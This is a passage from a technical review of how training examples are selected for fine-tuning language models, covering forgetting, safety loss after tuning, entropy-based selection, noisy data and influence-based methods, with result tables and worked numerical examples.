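| SAFE-DRIFT | 3.4 ± 1.4 | −3.5 ± 3.2 | 4.00 |

Prismatic with the penalty scored only 0.4 points lower on the target, far less than the deviation, and 4.4 points higher on the reference tests. This fits poorly with Jung and colleagues' description of these results as different points on one trade-off. The penalty does require extra computation on the reference prompts throughout training. SAFE-DRIFT avoids that but computes gradients for the whole pool beforehand, which in the programming experiment took nearly five times as much compute as training on its subset. The two remedies could also work together, but the study did not test this.

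Another approach reweights the training examples and needs no reference set. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to examples on which the pretrained model already has a low loss. These examples require less change to the model, so it stays closer to its pretrained state. Gemma 2 2B, tuned this way on mathematics problems, had 0.8% lower accuracy on GSM8K than with ordinary tuning, but kept 5.4% more accuracy on the pretraining datasets. The method is nearly the opposite of IFD, which selects difficult examples, and its results suggest that hard examples may lead to more forgetting.

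### Safety behaviour and other languages

Several groups have found that tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the training data contains nothing obviously harmful. In *DataShield* (2026), harmless-looking subsets of the same size had very different effects on safety, so the choice of examples matters as well as their number. The paper's method uses these differences to identify risky examples before training.

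Removing whole examples may also discard useful material. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) instead leaves out only the parts of a response that seem to weaken safety. It did better than a method that selects whole examples, both at preserving safety and on the intended task. According to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), how well safety behaviour lasts also depends on how similar the fine-tuning data is to the data that first taught that behaviour.

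Liu, Wang and colleagues compared the safety of models tuned on a random half of their data and on a selected half. The models tuned on the selected half were safer in all three domains, but every tuned model was less safe than the original. Their method does not select for safety, so there is little reason to rely on this benefit with other data.

There is less evidence on languages. *LangGPS* (2025) found that existing selection methods give inconsistent gains when a model trains on several languages at once, because they don't account for how the model represents each language. It first filters the training pool by how clearly the model separates the languages, then applies an existing selection method to what remains.

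### When one rule does not suit every domain

A selection rule that works in one domain can fail in another because tuning affects the model differently there. Su and colleagues studied this using entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. For two possible tokens, the entropy is 0.69 if each has a probability of 0.5, and 0.33 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

Their method, InstructDiff, first tunes the model on a random 10% of the pool. It then compares the average entropy of each response under the base model and the briefly tuned one:

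$$\Delta H = H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{tuned}}$$

Tuning lowered the entropy of nearly every general request and medical question (a positive $\Delta H$), meaning the model became more certain of what to write. Entropy rose for about half of the mathematics examples. Su and colleagues suggest that solving problems benefits from keeping several lines of reasoning open, whereas general requests benefit from settling on a standard kind of answer.

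InstructDiff discards the 10% of examples whose loss changed most in each direction, then selects from the rest those with the lowest $\Delta H$. In mathematics, this favours examples whose entropy rose most. In the other two domains, it favours those whose entropy fell only slightly. Su and colleagues describe both as choosing the smallest shifts, which is not quite right for mathematics.

They tested it alongside simpler rules, using the same four pools of 10,000 examples as in their perplexity experiments. The average scores were:

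| Selection rule | Mathematics | General requests | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.8 | 3.8 | 46.8 | 40.8 |
| IFD | 22.0 | 6.5 | 44.6 | 37.1 |
| Longest responses | 18.8 | 7.0 | 38.9 | 43.0 |
| Lowest entropy | 29.8 | 7.0 | 37.7 | 42.7 |
| Highest entropy | 21.6 | 4.5 | 57.0 | 40.6 |
| InstructDiff | 31.6 | 7.5 | 56.4 | 45.1 |

IFD beat random selection on general requests but did worse than it in the other three domains. Selecting the lowest-entropy examples worked well for mathematics but very badly for medicine, where the untuned model scored 47.9. InstructDiff was the only rule in the table that beat random selection in all four domains.

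The method's lead may not hold in larger pools. Its advantage over random selection fell from 5.8 points to 1.9 with a pool of 100,000 mathematics examples, and from 3.7 to 0.8 with a pool of 52,000 general requests. Su and colleagues also found that medical data needed a milder filter than mathematics, so the method still needs some adjustment for each domain.

Each model was trained and tested in a single domain, so these experiments test whether the method transfers between domains. Nearly all general and medical examples have a positive $\Delta H$, while about half of the mathematics examples have a negative one. This suggests that selecting the lowest values from a combined pool would take mathematics examples first and might leave out the other domains almost entirely. Ranking examples within each domain would avoid this, but would require deciding how much of the subset to give each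 domain.

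## Noisy examples

Even within a single domain, a selection rule can fail because some of the examples it ranks are noisy. A random subset contains roughly the same share of noisy examples as the pool, while selecting by score can lower that share or raise it sharply.

*Enhancing Data Quality in Federated Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of noise that are common in real text: content that is cut short by a length limit, missing key terms, or entirely wrong. A fluent response can also be paired with the wrong instruction, and the instruction can contain typing errors. In targeted selection, the target set may also contain errors.

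### Wrong outputs and untidy inputs

Errors in responses do much more harm than errors in instructions. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the two on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. To corrupt the outputs, the researchers reversed sentiment labels and replaced answers and translations with unrelated ones. To corrupt the inputs, they put typing errors into about 10% of the words or grammatical errors into about 15%. With 40% of the training examples corrupted, the scores were:

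| Task and model | Clean data | Wrong outputs | Typing errors | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Qwen2 0.5B | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama 2 7B | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, Qwen2 0.5B | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama 2 7B | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, Qwen2 0.5B | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama 2 7B | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

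Individual figures are unreliable. On question answering, for example, Llama 2 scored far lower with 30% wrong answers (52.2) than with 40%. But wrong outputs did the most harm in every row. Translation suffered least, perhaps because a model can still learn to write French from an unrelated French sentence.

A selection method would therefore gain little by avoiding typing errors in instructions and much more by avoiding wrong responses, which are harder to detect.

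### What loss and IFD select

Suppose a pool contains five responses to an instruction to name the capital of Australia in a full sentence, with these losses:

| Response | Loss alone | Loss given the instruction | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (Canberra) | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Wrong answer (Sydney) | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Paragraph about Australia's climate | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Pancake recipe | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
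| Random characters | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.99 |

Selecting the examples with the highest loss takes the random characters first and the correct answer last. Selecting those with the lowest loss avoids the random characters but keeps both answers about Australia's capital, and it ranks the wrong answer above the correct one if the model has learned the common misconception that the capital is Sydney.

IFD discards the recipe because the instruction makes the recipe harder to predict. The climate paragraph only loosely fits the instruction, but it passes the cut-off and ranks near the top, just below the random characters. The perplexity version of IFD ties the climate paragraph and the random characters at 0.90. A ratio just under 1 can mean that an instruction is demanding, or that it has almost nothing to do with the response.

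An example that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia gets a low IFD, so the method would probably leave it out. The score is low because Sydney is a predictable reply to the question, as is the correct answer, Canberra. IFD doesn't measure whether a response is true.

Neither score is much use for detecting responses that stop too early. The remaining words may all be sensible, leaving the end-of-response marker as the only sign of the error. If the model gives that marker a probability of 0.001, it adds 6.9 to the total loss, but this raises the average over 100 tokens by only 0.07.

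Typing errors in an instruction, by contrast, make it less useful for predicting the response. This raises the example's IFD and moves it up the ranking, even though its response is fine. Fu and colleagues concluded from similar small changes that a high IFD sometimes reflects superficial features of an example rather than its quality.

### A wrong answer in the right format

Influence-based selection should handle random characters well, but plausible errors are harder to filter out. The gradient of a random string is largely unrelated to that of a sensible target example, so the cosine between them will be close to zero, and dividing by the gradient's length prevents a large gradient from raising the score.

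Suppose one direction in a model's parameters controls the format of an answer and another controls whether the answer is right. A target example has the gradient (3, 1), because most of its tokens concern wording and format and only a few carry the answer. A candidate in the same format with a wrong answer has the gradient (3, −1). Its inner product with the target gradient is 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8, and both gradients have a length of √10, so their cosine is 0.8. A candidate with a correct answer in an unrelated format has the gradient (0, 1) and a cosine of only 0.32, so LESS would select the candidate with the wrong answer first.

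The same applies to a response taken from another question if it is of the right type, such as a year for a question about a date. LESS would probably still have matched the Bengali history question with the English one about quantum computers if the English answer had given the wrong year.

### One bad example in a target set of nine

Unlike an error in the pool, which affects one candidate, an error in the target set can affect the whole ranking. With round-robin selection and nine target examples, each determines a ninth of the subset. One wrong target example therefore determines 1,111 of 10,000 training examples, even if the other eight produce closely matching rankings.

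Averaging the target gradients can reduce the damage. Suppose eight of nine gradients point in the correct direction, the ninth comes from a wrong response and is at right angles to them, and all nine have the same length. The average then points along (8, 1), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the correct direction. But a wrong response tends to have low probability under the model, which makes its gradient larger. If the ninth gradient is ten times as long as the others, the average points along (8, 10) and the cosine falls to 0.62.

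*ProGen* (2022), which generates training data for text classifiers, uses an influence function that tolerates wrong labels. It replaces cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the label and the prediction. If a model gives a label probability $p$, ordinary cross-entropy pushes that label's score up with a strength of $1-p$, and the reverse version does so with a strength proportional to $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.01$, these two factors are 0.99 and about 0.01, so a label with a very low probability has hardly any effect under the reverse version. The two losses did about equally well with a clean validation set, and the reverse version did better with a noisy one. But it also weakens the effect of correct labels to which the model gives a low probability, and those may be the ones it most needs to learn.

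### Pools with deliberate errors

The clearest test would be to corrupt a known share of a pool and count how many corrupted examples each method selects. Such tests seem to be rare for instruction tuning, and the closest studies evaluate the trained model instead. Few of these studies include IFD, and most omit LESS.

Earlier work on images shows that favouring high-loss examples can increase errors when labels are noisy. In *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (2021), a method that does this and standard training both had an error rate of 4.3% on clean photographs. When a quarter of the labels were random, the method's error rate was 9.0%, against 8.5% for standard training. With half the labels random, the rates were 14.7% and 13.3%. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) explains why, using an experiment with 20% wrong labels. The loss on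 the noisy examples stayed high, so loss-driven methods kept selecting them.

The most direct comparison for language models comes from federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. In *FedDQC*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2024) lowered the quality of half of each of four specialised datasets, then trained Llama 2 7B on the examples that various scores selected. One of these scores, DataInf, approximates the older, Hessian-based influence function. The table shows results with the data spread evenly across organisations. Results are win rates for FiQA, similarity to a reference text for Mol-Instructions, and accuracy for the other two datasets.

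| Training data | PubMedQA (medicine) | FiQA (finance) | AQUA-RAT (mathematics) | Mol-Instructions (molecules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, half of it low-quality | 68.1 | 26.6 | 20.5 | 80.9 |
| Selected by perplexity | 70.3 | 43.7 | 22.4 | 80.9 |
| Selected by DataInf | 72.8 | 45.7 | 22.4 | 81.1 |
| Selected by IFD | 71.4 | 62.2 | 24.4 | 81.2 |
| FedDQC | 75.1 | 72.1 | 29.0 | 81.9 |
| Original data | 75.0 | – | 29.9 | 81.2 |

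IFD did better than perplexity on all four tasks and better than DataInf on three. That would be surprising if IFD had selected mostly bad examples, so its cut-off may have removed many mismatched pairs. Du and colleagues adapted both IFD and DataInf slightly to the federated setting, so the result may not hold for the standard versions.

FedDQC scores an example by how much the instruction lowers the total loss on the response. It keeps the examples with the largest drops, which are roughly those with the lowest IFD. In the table above, it would keep the two answers about the capital and reject the rest. The method also trains on the selected examples in order, from the highest score to the lowest, so its lead may come partly from this ordering.

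In their original tests on Alpaca, Li and colleagues found that the lowest-IFD examples trained the worst model. The two results are compatible. When half of a pool is bad, a response that the instruction makes easy to predict probably at least matches that instruction. In a cleaner pool, selecting low-IFD examples mostly picks ones the model has little left to learn from. Whether low-IFD or high-IFD examples are better therefore depends on how noisy the pool is, which users may not know.

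Zhao and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the average score of ten trusted examples and discarding everything in the pool that scores below it. In their tests on medical questions, with all the data in one place, Llama 2 7B averaged 39.8 on knowledge tests when trained on the mixed-quality data and 44.2 when trained only on the good data. Filtering by perplexity gave 39.9, and filtering by DataInf gave 41.2. Filtering by a ratio with the same formula as IFD gave 44.5. However, they describe a high ratio as a sign that the response fits the question, when by that formula it means the reverse, so it is unclear whether the experiment kept the examples with high or low ratios.

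Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, weight training examples differently instead of discarding some. They measure how far the loss on a response falls when the prompt includes three similar examples from a trusted set, and give more weight to responses with larger falls. They corrupted the written reasoning in a random share of the GSM8K training problems. Weighted training on the corrupted data gave results close to those of ordinary training on the original data.

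Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared their method with LESS only on a different dataset with no added errors, where the two did about equally well. Their method also relies on the trusted set being correct. They warn that if this set is noisy or unrepresentative, the model may match it well and still generalise poorly.

### Self-influence

The influence method with the best record of finding errors uses no target set. It measures self-influence, which is how much training on an example changes the model's loss on that same example. TracIn calculates this as the learning rate times the squared length of the example's gradient. Suppose a film review is positive, and a classifier gives that label a probability of 90%. The gradient's length is proportional to 0.1 if the review is labelled correctly and 0.9 if it is mislabelled as negative. After squaring, the mislabelled review has 81 times as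 much self-influence.

TracIn finds wrong labels by measuring each example's influence on itself, but this does not work with LESS. To correct for response length, LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity, and the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1, so every example would get the same score.

Self-influence is useful for cleaning data only if it ranks examples similarly each time the model is trained. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, tested this by training models twice with different starting points, data orders and batch sizes, then comparing the top-ranked tenth of examples from each run. For a question-answering model, the two sets shared 78% to 88% of their examples, depending on the method and the layers used. For a translation model trained on very noisy web text, they shared only 41% to 65%. Ordinary influence was much less stable in an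 earlier study, with an overlap of at most 33%.

The rankings changed more when Bejan and colleagues switched to a larger model or a different kind of attention, so a proxy model may be a poor way to find the examples that are noisy for the model to be trained. Their models had at most 770 million parameters, and the results may differ for larger ones.

Even a stable ranking does not separate errors from rare but correct examples. If the review above is sarcastic and therefore negative, its label is correct, but its self-influence is the same as if the label were wrong. Bejan and colleagues found that real-world outliers, unlike artificial label errors, can be spread across both high and low scores, so removing a fixed top percentage can be ineffective. They propose letting the training process learn which bands of the ranking to draw from. The choice of influence estimate also matters. *Unraveling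 Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* (2025), which filters examples for use in prompts, prefers a Hessian-based method to TracIn because it detects mislabelled examples better.

### Joint influence and JI2S

Some recent papers propose selection methods as remedies for noisy instruction data. *JI2S* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the 1,000 hand-picked LIMA examples as a target set for selecting 1,000 examples from Alpaca. One error among 1,000 targets matters much less than one among nine.

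They also add a term for how pairs of examples interact. Suppose the target loss is $\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2$, the model starts at $\theta = 0$, and each of two examples moves $\theta$ up by 0.4. One example lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.18, a fall of 0.32. Both together lower it to 0.02, a fall of 0.48 instead of the 0.64 that adding their separate effects would predict. The missing 0.16 comes from the curvature of the loss. For two examples with Adam updates $\Gamma_i$ and $\Gamma_j$, it is approximately

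$$\eta^2\, \Gamma_i^{\top} H\, \Gamma_j$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the target loss. JI2S lowers an example's score in proportion to the sum of its interactions with the other examples in the pool.

The interaction term corrects for redundancy rather than error. It heavily penalises a good example whose update resembles many others in the pool, but barely penalises a corrupted example whose update is unlike any other. The term also made little difference to the results. Llama 2 7B averaged 64.6 on four benchmarks at the best weight, and 64.2 both without the term and at the weights just above and below the best.

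Training on the 1,000 examples JI2S selected beat training on all of Alpaca, by 1.3 points for Llama 2 7B and 4.8 for Mistral 7B. But with Mistral, 1,000 examples from LIMA, AlpaGasus or DEITA came within half a point of JI2S, which suggests most of the gain came from training on less of Alpaca. The main comparison has no random subset to check this, and the experiments did not add known errors to the pool.

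### Signal-to-noise selection

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, look for noise in the disagreement between several models. They train five LoRA adapters on GPT-2 for two epochs over the whole pool and record the length of each example's gradient after each epoch. The score is

$$u = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{G_1 + \epsilon} \cdot \frac{1}{V_2 + \epsilon}$$

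where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the average lengths over the five adapters after each epoch, $V_2$ is the variance between adapters after the second, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The first factor is high for examples that the adapters learn quickly. The second is low when they still disagree, which the researchers treat as a sign of ambiguity or noise.

This penalty would not apply to a wrong answer that all five adapters learn equally well. Another problem is that the formula strongly favours examples with small gradients, which Xia and colleagues found to be typical of long responses. Suppose an example's gradient length falls from 2.0 to 1.0, a relative fall of 0.5. If the variance is also 0.5, the score is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. Another example has gradients a tenth as long, with the same relative fall and the same relative disagreement. Its variance is 100 times smaller, so its score is 100.

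The method matched or beat both random selection and Superfiltering in 19 of 24 comparisons on Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4, as scored by two judge models. Leaving out the variance lowered the winning score by 0.23 when all of Llama 2 7B's parameters were trained on 5% or 10% of Alpaca. The variance term clearly matters there, but it could help by favouring long responses, which judges tend to like, rather than by removing noise. Human judges preferred two models trained on selected tenths of the datasets to models trained on the full datasets, by 44 to 37 and 49 to 43, but margins this small could be chance.

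### When wrong answers help

Removing errors can also hurt performance. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 8B write out its reasoning on mathematics problems and MMLU questions, then sorted the results by whether the final answer matched the reference. They trained other models for 20 epochs on either matching or non-matching examples, using equal numbers of each (about 3,600 for mathematics). The table shows scores after training on the mathematics examples, with scores for the matching set listed first.

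| Model | Mathematics | MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.6 → 37.2 | 41.5 → 52.4 | 45.0 → 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.5 → 53.5 | 51.4 → 66.2 | 51.0 → 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.2 → 63.8 | 65.9 → 75.8 | 63.9 → 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0 → 74.1 | 71.3 → 81.2 | 66.6 → 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 → 20.5 | 36.7 → 51.1 | 39.5 → 49.2 |

The non-matching examples led to much better results outside mathematics with every model. Tian and colleagues argue that the reasoning in these examples is often mostly valid and that its variety keeps the model from learning narrow shortcuts. In one of their examples, the model misreads the scale of a graph and gets 320 miles instead of 160. It then correctly divides by five hours and gets 64 miles per hour instead of 32.

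However, many of these examples may contain no mistake. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics examples (about 71%) in a category for cases where the reference answer was wrong or the checking program misread a correct answer. If that classification is right, the reasoning in those examples was correct, and the filter was removing good data.

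The MMLU examples are a better test because only 23% of them fell into that category, and their benefit was much smaller. Training on non-matching MMLU examples raised mathematics scores by 3.0 to 4.3 points for the three smaller models, but not for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter ones. It also lowered the four Qwen models' scores by 2.3 to 5.0 points on the general tests closest to the training data.

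Difficulty and answer format could explain some of the remaining gains. Models make more mistakes on hard problems, so the non-matching examples probably came from harder problems. Untuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, far below chance, so these scores partly reflect whether a model states its answer in a format that can be scored. The result applies to long reasoning from a capable model, where a wrong conclusion may follow many sound steps. It does not support keeping mismatched responses or wrong one-word answers.

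Tian and colleagues then train on all the examples, giving more weight to those whose loss is falling slowly. For Qwen2.5 7B trained on mathematics, this raised the mathematics average from 52.7 with equal weights to 55.2, and the average on the three general tests from 65.6 to 67.3. Signal-to-noise selection does nearly the reverse, since it favours examples that a model learns quickly. Slow progress can mean that an example is wrong or that it is hard, and neither method distinguishes the two cases.
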